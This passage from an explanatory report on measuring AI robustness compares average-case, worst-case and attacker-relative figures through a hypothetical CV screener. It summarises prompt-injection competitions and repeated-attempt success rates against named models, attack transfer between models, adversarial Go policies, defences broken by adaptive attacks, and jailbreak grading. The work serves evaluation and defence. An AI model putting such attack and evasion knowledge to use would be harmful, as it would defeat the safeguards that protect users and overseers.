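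The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one attempt per rule, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules. With ten attempts, most models broke close to 100%. These percentages apply to attackers who already have a collection of proven attacks, and someone starting from nothing would do worse. The results are also good evidence that attacks can be reused across models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses. One attack, with only the request changed, succeeded for 58% of the rules on one Google model and 33% on models from two other companies.

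More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. The competition's organisers compared resistance with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak link. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its resistance did not improve by a similar amount. For a buyer, a high accuracy figure is therefore not a reliable sign that a model will resist search.

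*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results look better than the earlier competition's, but the task was harder, because the agent's final answer also had to show no sign of the attack. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would reach even odds of at least one success after 139 attempts. Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly. It held five rounds between January and August 2026 and has since added a three-week contest with large prizes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company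 Reflection.

### What developers report for repeated attempts

Some developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, now include success rates for more than one attempt. The table compares Anthropic's results for two models with the rates the attempts formula would give if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on a February 2026 system card.

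| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Equal, independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% after 200 | 0% |

The measured rates for repeated attempts are at or below the rates the formula gives, as expected from concavity when some attacks or settings are much harder than others. They are still many times higher than the single-attempt rates. For Opus 4.5, the growth is close to a power law. Extending it from the rates at 10 and 100 attempts would give about 82% after 1,000, but two points are too few for a reliable forecast.

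The setting matters at least as much as the number of attempts. On a graphical interface, prompt injection succeeded against the model in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts, and extra safeguards lowered that rate to 57.1%. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in the coding task. A single number for "resistance to prompt injection" would hide these differences.

Newer models resist attacks better, sometimes much better. In one of Anthropic's own tests, run without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a cheaper model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate below 1% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark and describes the rate after 100 attempts as near zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)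 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls the model the company's most robust so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. Repeated attempts do not always lead to a failure, but a buyer can see this only if the developer reports the success rate over many attempts.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, Google published no test of prompt injection, and Meta's results did not show repeated attempts. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.2 models on attacks from the same data it had used for training, and acknowledged that such tests "overrepresent robustness" because it can test only attacks it knows about.

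### A losing position for a superhuman Go program

Go programs offer a cleaner test, because nobody can dispute who won. KataGo, a leading program, plays far better than any human. Its record against ordinary opponents, a kind of average-case figure, would suggest that it almost never loses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It won by steering games into situations where KataGo made serious blunders, which hardly ever come up when both sides are trying to play well.

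The same program also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Finding the method took machine training, but human experts could then learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

The equivalent for the CV screener would be a style of CV that no ordinary applicant writes and that nearly always gets through. Such CVs could be too rare in the provider's test to visibly affect the 2%.

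### Do people really search?

Competitions and laboratories show what people can do when paid to search, but critics reply that few real attackers behave this way. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues make the best-known version of this argument, with the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient shows how to change each part of an input to push a model's output in a chosen direction, and calculating it normally requires access to the model's internals. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group worked with industry and could not identify any real-world attacker who had used gradients.

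Two further papers support the critics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) looks at systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Outsiders can't see inside these systems, which aren't built to answer their queries, and an attacker can't change network traffic freely without breaking it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that other authors had described as "real-world", mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Academics had carried out some of them without malicious intent, and others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

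These are good reasons not to assume that every system has many attackers, but they are weaker for the CV screener, because applicants can search for inputs that make it fail. Attacks are also possible without gradients. An applicant can reword a CV, and *A No-Defense Defense* itself cites the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that the most practical attacks are simple changes of this kind, made without any knowledge of the model.

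Rate limits and account bans are a stronger reply, because they reduce n, the number of tries. If each person can send only five applications a year to employers that use the screener, an applicant with a 2% chance per try has about a 10% chance of getting through that year, compared with 64% for fifty tries. But because the limit applies to each person, a CV-writing firm with 300 clients can still make 300 tries by sending one application for each. At 2% per try, at least one will almost certainly get through. Bans are harder to use here than against someone who sends thousands of messages to a chatbot, because an unsuitable applicant who is rejected and applies elsewhere looks like any other job-seeker.

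AI has also made searching for failures less work, because it can write the inputs. Jones and colleagues had a language model produce 100,000 test queries from a single instruction. They then studied whether an attacker with a fixed budget should use a cheap model to write many queries or an expensive one to write fewer, better ones. Using their forecasts to choose was right 63% of the time, modestly better than the 54% from always choosing the same option, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference. Someone searching the CV screener could have a chatbot write fifty versions of a CV in a few minutes, but getting fifty answers from employers would still take months. Waiting for answers therefore now limits such a search more than writing the CVs does.

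The original test can't show what share of applicants would search for failing inputs. That share probably varies with the job, how easy each try is, and how widely people know that an employer uses the screener. Once the screener is in use, a provider could look for signs of searching, such as many applicants suddenly using the same unusual phrases.

### Gaming the screener or becoming a better applicant

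An applicant can change a CV and then get through without having exploited a mistake. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) offers a way to tell when an applicant has exploited one. It describes a game in which a Jury first chooses a rule for accepting people. A Contestant learns about the rule and may then change the input at some cost, choosing the response with the highest payoff. Whether a decision is correct depends on the Contestant's original input, not the altered one. The paper calls it *gaming* when people alter their attributes in this way to get a better result.

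Suppose a screener counts the relevant skills listed in a CV and passes anyone with at least six, and that people who really have six are suitable. Adding a false skill takes an applicant an hour, and an interview is worth three hours of work to them. An applicant with three real skills will then add three false ones and pass. If the employer raises the limit to nine, someone with five real skills would need four false ones, which isn't worth the effort, while someone with six can still reach nine. The screener makes the right decisions again, but only if suitable applicants with fewer than nine real skills pad their CVs, and those who refuse to lie are rejected.

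The solution also depends on knowing how long it takes to fake a skill. If a writing tool cuts the work to half an hour per skill, an applicant can manage six false skills, and those with only three real ones pass again. Hardt and colleagues prove that when the effort needed for each change can follow any pattern, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the same game with an easier aim, which is to find a rule that no small change would improve.

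The game also assumes that applicants know the rule. In practice many don't, but they can learn enough about it through repeated search to act as if they did.

Suppose the screener rejects three applicants at first and passes each of them after a change. The first games the screener by copying phrases from the job advertisement without having the skills, so the pass is an error. The second was suitable all along but had described the relevant experience badly, so the pass is correct. The third takes a course and acquires the missing skill, which changes the correct decision. The model of Hardt and colleagues does not cover the third applicant, because an alteration in their game never changes the correct decision. A provider would have to treat the application after the course as a new case with a new label.

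To measure how search affects the false-pass rate, a provider must judge each applicant's real suitability separately from the CV. It can then vary the CV's wording, keep the suitability label fixed, and count only the passes of unsuitable applicants. If it took the label from the altered CV instead, every pass obtained by lying would count as a correct decision, and measured accuracy could rise as more applicants lied.

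## Worst-case figures: attack tests and mathematical guarantees

A provider that keeps each applicant's suitability label fixed and varies the wording of the CV still has to decide how to count the results. The share of versions that wrongly pass is another average. A *worst-case figure* is the share of cases in which no allowed change to the input causes a failure, so an applicant counts as a failure if even one version of the CV wrongly passes. This includes the applicant who looked 99.9% robust under random rewording because only one of 1,000 possible rewordings got through.

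### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

Let A(x) be the *allowed set* for an input x, meaning x itself and every altered version that the test permits. *Adversarial risk* is the chance that at least one of them makes the system wrong:

adversarial risk = P(f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in A(x)), with (x, y) drawn at random from D

*Robust accuracy* is 1 minus the adversarial risk. It can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, because the set includes the unaltered input, and allowing more changes never raises it. The formula takes the worst case over changes but averages over inputs drawn from the distribution D, so the provider still needs a large and representative sample of applicants.

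Suppose again that each CV has ten places where the applicant can choose between two phrases, which gives 1,024 versions. The 5,000 unsuitable applicants in the provider's test would then have about 5.1 million CVs between them, few enough to run them all through the screener. If 600 of the applicants have at least one version that passes, the worst-case false-pass rate is 12%, compared with 2% for the original CVs. The false-pass rate for applicants like those in the test can't exceed 12% with these wordings, however often they retry.

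This figure does not reflect how much effort an attack takes. An attacker who succeeds with one version in 1,024 counts the same as one who succeeds with one in two, and limits on an attacker's time or access do not change the result.

### Which changes should count

Most research on worst-case figures uses images, because the allowed versions of an image are easy to define. CIFAR-10, a common test collection, contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard CIFAR-10 limit, written 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and each value has up to 17 options within this limit, so a single image has up to 17^3,072, or roughly 10^3,780, allowed versions.

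Other tests limit the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

Robust accuracy means little unless the reader knows which changes to the input were allowed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected results for 186 image models that their developers had trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy averaged 53.4% for the 98 models tested against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and 76.4% for the 20 tested against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. The two groups contain different models, which may explain some of the gap, but Bunzel also regards the Euclidean limit as the weaker threat. Resistance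 to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that a model trained to resist small pixel changes was only 55% accurate on images with severely altered contrast, compared with about 86% for an ordinary model.

The correct answer also has to stay the same throughout the allowed set, and even a tight limit on pixel changes doesn't ensure this. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the images that fooled their best model. They estimated that about 10% of attacked images, such as a picture of a horse that people had stopped seeing as a horse, no longer fit their original label. A model that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 90% on this test.

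The allowed set is much harder to define for CVs. Ideally, the provider would include every CV that could describe the same person, but nobody can list them all. Counting changed letters doesn't work, because adding "not" to "I am licensed to drive" changes only three letters but reverses the meaning, while rewriting every sentence can leave all the facts the same. Chatbots have the same problem, because a user can translate a request or put it into a story, using almost none of the original words.

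If the changes covered by a worst-case figure include false claims, an unsuitable applicant can copy a suitable applicant's CV word for word. A screener that sees only the CV must then treat both applicants alike, so any screener that passes some suitable CV has a worst-case false-pass rate of 100%. Better training can't solve this, though an employer can ask to see diplomas. The provider therefore has to limit the figure to a narrower set of changes that it can describe, such as a list of rewordings, hidden text, and phrases copied from the job advertisement.

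Narrowing the set of allowed inputs can remove most of the failures. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task in which they knew the correct answer for every possible input. They found adversarial errors almost everywhere, but 90% disappeared when they allowed only images of the kind the task could produce. Most of the remaining errors were on borderline cases that people also find difficult. This restriction suits a system whose inputs come from nature, but it doesn't suit a CV screener, because applicants can write CVs that don't look like other people's.

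### Attack tests and certificates

If a CV had forty such places instead of ten, each applicant would have about a trillion versions, too many to test them all. The provider could still search for versions that pass, or try to prove that none do.

An attack test searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. For images, the usual method is *projected gradient descent*. It starts from a random point in the allowed set and moves every colour value slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. It then moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range, and repeats the process, perhaps 40 times. If the model is wrong at the end, the tester has proof of a failure. Otherwise, the tester knows only that this attack didn't work, and a better one might.

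A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the output. Here the uncertainty runs the other way. A certified input is safe within the limit, but an input without a certificate may be safe too, because the method of proof may be too weak to show it. This gives a range for the true value on a given test set:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

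Suppose an attack finds a passing version for 450 of the 5,000 unsuitable applicants, and a certificate proves that none exists for another 4,000. Neither method settles the remaining 550 cases, so the screener's robust accuracy on unsuitable applicants is between 80% and 91%. A provider that ran only the attack test could report 91%, which is the maximum, but an employer would probably read it as a minimum.

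The range between provable accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow. RobustBench, a public ranking of image models by robust accuracy, includes a CIFAR-10 model whose designers trained it to be easy to verify. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%. The highest-ranked model has an accuracy under attack of 73.71%, which is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

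### How randomised smoothing produces a guarantee

Randomised smoothing can certify large networks because it doesn't depend on how they work inside. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and runs an existing classifier on each copy. The resulting "smoothed" classifier gives the answer chosen most often. A small deliberate change to the image shifts all the noisy copies slightly, which can't alter the vote by much.

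Cohen and colleagues proved how far the image can move before the vote might change:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the converted values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No change to the input with a Euclidean length below 1.16 can then alter g's answer.

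The proof uses the classifier that would lose votes fastest while still matching the observed probabilities. With two classes, this classifier has a straight boundary between them. A change of length d directly towards that boundary cuts the winner's probability from 99% to Φ(2.326 − d/0.5), where Φ is the reverse conversion. The probability is about 91% at a length of 0.5, 63% at 1.0 and 50% at 1.16, where the two answers are tied. Any other classifier with the same starting probability would have at least these probabilities after changes of the same length.

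The provider has to estimate p_A from a sample. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With noise of 0.5, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of about 0.75, and 100,000 certify about 1.9. Large guarantees are slow to produce because they need so many copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, and for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 kinds of object, each certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics card. A prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

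| Allowed Euclidean length | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It applies to g, not f, so a deployer who runs the original network without the noise has no guarantee. When the vote is close, the prediction procedure can return no answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could deliberately push images towards close votes. In the CV case, this would give a recruiter more applications to read.

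Smoothing with bell-curve noise certifies only round regions, in which changes up to the same length are safe in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes. A provider can't add a number such as 0.5 to a word, so for a CV it would need another kind of noise, such as deleting words at random, and a proof for that noise. The guarantee might cover the removal of a few words but not a complete rewrite.

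### Formal verification and its limits

Exact formal verification turns a network's calculations into equations and inequalities, and a solver then determines whether any allowed input changes the answer. The problem is NP-hard, so the work can grow extremely fast with the network's size. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Even at that size, exact methods worked only for networks whose training had restricted what they could learn.

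Other methods are faster but may fail to certify an input that is safe. Many go through the network layer by layer and calculate a range that each activation must stay within. Suppose a network computes two values that both equal the input, then subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if the input can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a method that tracks the two ranges separately puts the result between −0.2 and 0.2, because it ignores that both values come from the same input. Over many layers, such errors build up until the range is too wide to prove that the input is safe.

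Verification software can also be wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs. A provider that declares a certified figure should therefore name the program and version that produced it.

### How near the failures must be

Under some conditions, the average error alone is enough to show that failures lie close to most inputs. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system is wrong on 2% of inputs. A typical input then lies about √10,000, or 100, from the centre. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, a theorem in geometry that Ford and colleagues apply to image models, limits the distance to the nearest failure:

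median distance to the nearest failure ≤ −σ × Φ⁻¹(average error)

With σ = 1 and an average error of 2%, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.05 of a failing input, which is about a fiftieth of their typical distance from the centre.

In the simplest case, the system fails whenever the first of the 10,000 numbers exceeds 2.05, which happens for 2% of inputs. If an input's first number is 0, raising it by slightly more than 2.05 causes a failure, with no change to the other 9,999. A random change of the same length would be spread over all 10,000 numbers and would typically move the first by only about 0.02. This is why random noise so rarely causes failures that a directed search finds easily. By the theorem, a flat boundary like this one is the best arrangement possible, because any other failure region with the same probability comes at least as close to half of the inputs.

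| Average error | At least half of inputs have a failure within |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.05 standard deviations |
| 0.1% | 3.09 standard deviations |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 standard deviations |

If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, an attacker who retries blindly needs twenty times as many tries. But this limit moves only about 50% farther out, so the improvement may barely hinder an attacker who can direct the search.

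Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated the effect on an artificial task. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a directed search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also proved that, for any model on this task, the error rate limits how far away errors can be on average. The networks they trained came close to this limit, so the only way to push errors much further away on this task is to make far fewer of them.

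Real images partly follow this pattern. Ford and colleagues added random noise to photographs and compared each model's error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find. For the five models they studied, the distances from the noisy images were close to the theoretical limit. The theorem applies only to the noisy images, but errors near the originals also appeared at roughly the distances a flat boundary would predict.

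Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images, a random image from the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an error, with a probability of at least:

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images. If U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99.9%. Real photographs of one kind of object resemble each other, so U is very large and the formula may guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues supported this with an experiment on enlarged handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Both have about the same number of values per image, but the photographs, which vary more, were far easier to attack. They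 call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

These results all assume that the system makes some errors, that the inputs have many dimensions and are spread out in a suitable way, and that the distance measured is one that matters to an attacker. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the result for spheres to a wider family of distributions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses a related theorem to show that even some untrained networks with random settings have adversarial examples. But Gilmer and colleagues found that real data can leave considerable room for improvement. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of images, at an average distance of 6.59,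 while an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

CVs do not follow a bell curve, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two of them. A false-pass rate of 2% therefore doesn't establish whether most rejected CVs are a few words away from passing or far from it, so the provider has to test this directly.

### How reported robustness collapsed under better attacks

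Researchers in this field have several times mistaken a failed attack for a real absence of failures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the failing inputs. For example, if a defence rounds off pixel values, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the attacker can't use the gradient to work out which way to change it. Athalye and colleagues got around such defences with attacks designed for them, in one case by replacing the step that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation.

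Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke a further series of published defences whose designers had already tested them this way. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a defence can pass the five usual checks for obfuscated gradients even when its apparent robustness comes from such gradients. A real gain in robustness should also improve accuracy on images with random noise, but the discredited defences that Ford and colleagues examined brought no such improvement, so even a plain average-case test would have caught some of the early failures.

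AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, made testing more uniform by combining four attacks that need no adjustment for each model. Its creators applied it to more than 50 defences and, as Talluri recounts, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench now uses AutoAttack to rank models. The table shows some RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit.

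| Model | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| ClusTR, 2020 | 91.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ClusTR was published as a defence, but AutoAttack fools it on every test image, as it does the ordinary model. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but a stronger attack moves it to second. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks for this reason, especially where there are signs that AutoAttack has overestimated a model's robustness.

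Robust accuracy has risen by about 30 points since 2018, mainly through *adversarial training*, in which the model trains on images that an attack has altered. But the 2024 model from Bartoldson and colleagues was still first in the ranking when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used it for comparison. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 kinds of object, the best model on RobustBench reaches only 42.66% robust accuracy.

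Defences have continued to fail. Talluri describes 2025 work on *diffusion purification*, a defence that uses an image generator to clean an image before the model processes it. The defence's apparent robustness collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and repeated the random cleaning enough times. Defences for language models have also proved much weaker against attacks designed specifically to break them than their first tests suggested.

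A provider should report an attack figure with the name of the attack, the date and who ran it, because someone may later find an attack that lowers the figure, even if the product hasn't changed.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Hardened models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, but researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. One side, following a 2019 paper by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, argues that the loss is unavoidable on some tasks, because a robust model has to do without features that improve average accuracy but that an attacker can easily change.

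For the CV screener, phrases from the job advertisement may be a weak but real sign of suitability as long as few applicants copy them on purpose. The original screener passes 20% of unsuitable applicants who copy and 1% of those who don't, and its accuracy in the test is 97%. Suppose a second version ignores such phrases. It has a false-pass rate of 3% whether or not people copy and a false-reject rate of 6%, so its accuracy is 95.5%. If half of all unsuitable applicants start copying, the original's accuracy falls to about 93% on the same balanced mix of applicants, while the second version's stays at 95.5%. The second version is more accurate once more than about 21% of unsuitable applicants copy, but an employer who compared only the declared levels would choose the original.

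The opposing side argues that better definitions and training can largely remove the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy. Some evidence from RobustBench supports this. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary and a hardened model, has an ordinary accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Its ordinary accuracy is slightly higher than that of the ordinary model in the ranking.

The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The leading CIFAR-10 model is 1.1 points less accurate than RobustBench's ordinary model, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on record, which scores 99.5%. Bunzel tried to separate the effect of hardening from that of the network's design by comparing each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points with the Euclidean limit and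 7.6 points at 8/255. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the averages ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

In Bunzel's numbers, nearly every model scored below its matched baseline, and only two scored above it, both by about 0.4 points. This doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable, because the models also differ in training data and methods, and the gap has narrowed over time. It is safer for a provider choosing among today's methods to expect some loss and measure it.

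### What a worst-case declaration would cost a provider

Much of the computation happens during training, before the attack test. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. Their best model, which sorts tiny photographs into ten groups, trained on 300 million artificial images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips.

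Certificates are slow to compute. At 110 seconds per image, certifying 10,000 ImageNet pictures would take almost 13 days on one graphics card of the kind that Cohen and colleagues used, and the provider would have to repeat this for every new version of the model. An attack test takes less computing but more skill, because someone has to design attacks for the particular system. The tester also needs a good reason to try hard, which a provider testing its own product may lack.

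Reporting worst-case accuracy also puts a provider at a commercial disadvantage. A provider that could advertise 94% accuracy would have to put 74% beside it, or an even lower certified figure, and would look worse than a competitor that reported only average accuracy. Buyers can compare the two products fairly only if both providers use the same allowed set and the same kind of evidence.

The CV screener's provider could limit the computation by choosing a set of rewordings small enough to check completely. Checking all 1,024 rewordings would take 5.1 million runs, with no need for a special attack or a proof. The provider could then state that for 88% of the unsuitable applicants in its test, none of the listed rewordings led to a pass. The 95% confidence interval for similar applicants is about 87% to 89%. The statement would not cover other wordings, but an employer could see exactly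 which changes the provider had tried.

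## Figures tied to a described attacker

The CV screener's worst-case false-pass rate is 12% when the provider checks all 1,024 rewordings, but no applicant will send 1,024 applications. The 2% average has the opposite fault, because it applies only if everybody sends one. An employer who expects some people to apply for ten or fifty jobs needs a figure in between, which depends on what those people know and can do.

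An *attacker-relative figure* is a measure of resistance that holds only for a stated *threat model*, which describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The claim that a safe resists for ten minutes is incomplete unless it specifies whether the attacker has a hammer or a cutting torch. The claim that a CV screener "resists 50 tries" is incomplete without the same kind of detail.

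### The parts of a threat model

For a threat model T, the figure is:

success against T = P(an attacker who fits T causes at least one failure), with (x, y) drawn at random from D

The description needs eight parts. Two people who might search the CV screener differ in nearly all of them:

| Part | One unsuitable applicant | A dishonest CV-writing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An interview | Interviews for as many clients as possible |
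| Knowledge | The job advertisement and advice from forums | Records of which CVs got through, and where |
| Access | Sees an invitation or a rejection | Sees the same for 300 clients |
| Number of tries | Up to 50 | Thousands |
| Time | A year | A few months |
| Skill | Ordinary writing | Professional writing, some statistics |
| Equipment | A chatbot | A chatbot and perhaps its own licence for the screener |
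| What counts as success | One wrong pass | A style of CV that works for most clients |

Tries and time need separate entries because fifty tries may take a chatbot user an hour and a job applicant a year.

Some researchers leave the attacker's goal out of their definition of an attack. Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, count any input that may lead to unintended output, even if the user sent it by accident or out of curiosity. This definition is sensible for listing failures to fix but less useful for measuring resistance, because a curious user stops after a few tries, while someone who wants a job may keep trying.

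The definition of success can change a result as much as the attacker's skill can. For chatbots, testers may count a single forbidden answer, or only a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on a broad range of forbidden requests. Even universal jailbreaks differ in how much harm they permit. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give the attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The proposal is based on CVSS, the scale security specialists use to rate software flaws. Such a grade describes how serious a jailbreak is, but a buyer would still need to know how hard it was to find.

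### From one try to every try

Average-case and worst-case figures are the two extremes of this measure. A user who submits one ordinary input, with no interest in the outcome, gets an error at the average rate. An attacker who can try every input in the allowed set finds an error wherever one exists, so their success rate equals the adversarial risk. Any attacker who starts with the unaltered input and stays within that set has a success rate between the two.

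The screener with ten places for alternative phrases shows how the figure changes. Of the 5,000 unsuitable applicants, 100 pass with their original CV and another 500 have at least one rewording that passes. Suppose each of those 500 has exactly 16 passing rewordings among the 1,023 possible, and that applicants send their original CV first, then try rewordings at random without repeating any.

| Tries per applicant | Unsuitable applicants who get through |
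|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 7.5% |
| 200 | 11.7% |
| 1,024 | 12.0% |

All five numbers describe the same screener and applicants. A provider could truthfully quote any of them, and the employer can tell which one is relevant only from the left-hand column.

### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Security evaluators have used described attackers for decades. *Common Criteria* is an international scheme, standardised as ISO/IEC 15408, under which independent laboratories evaluate products such as smartcards and firewalls. Its companion handbook, the Common Evaluation Methodology, measures *attack potential*, the effort that an attack requires. An evaluation runs roughly as follows:

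1. The developer describes the product's environment and claims resistance to attackers of a certain strength.
2. The evaluators look for weaknesses and work out how someone could exploit each one.
3. They give each attack points for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment.
4. They add the points. Fewer than 10 means that an attacker with only "Basic" potential can succeed. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19) and High (20 to 24), and 25 or more is beyond High.
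5. The easiest workable attack decides the result. If it needs 10 points, the product withstands Basic attackers and no stronger ones.

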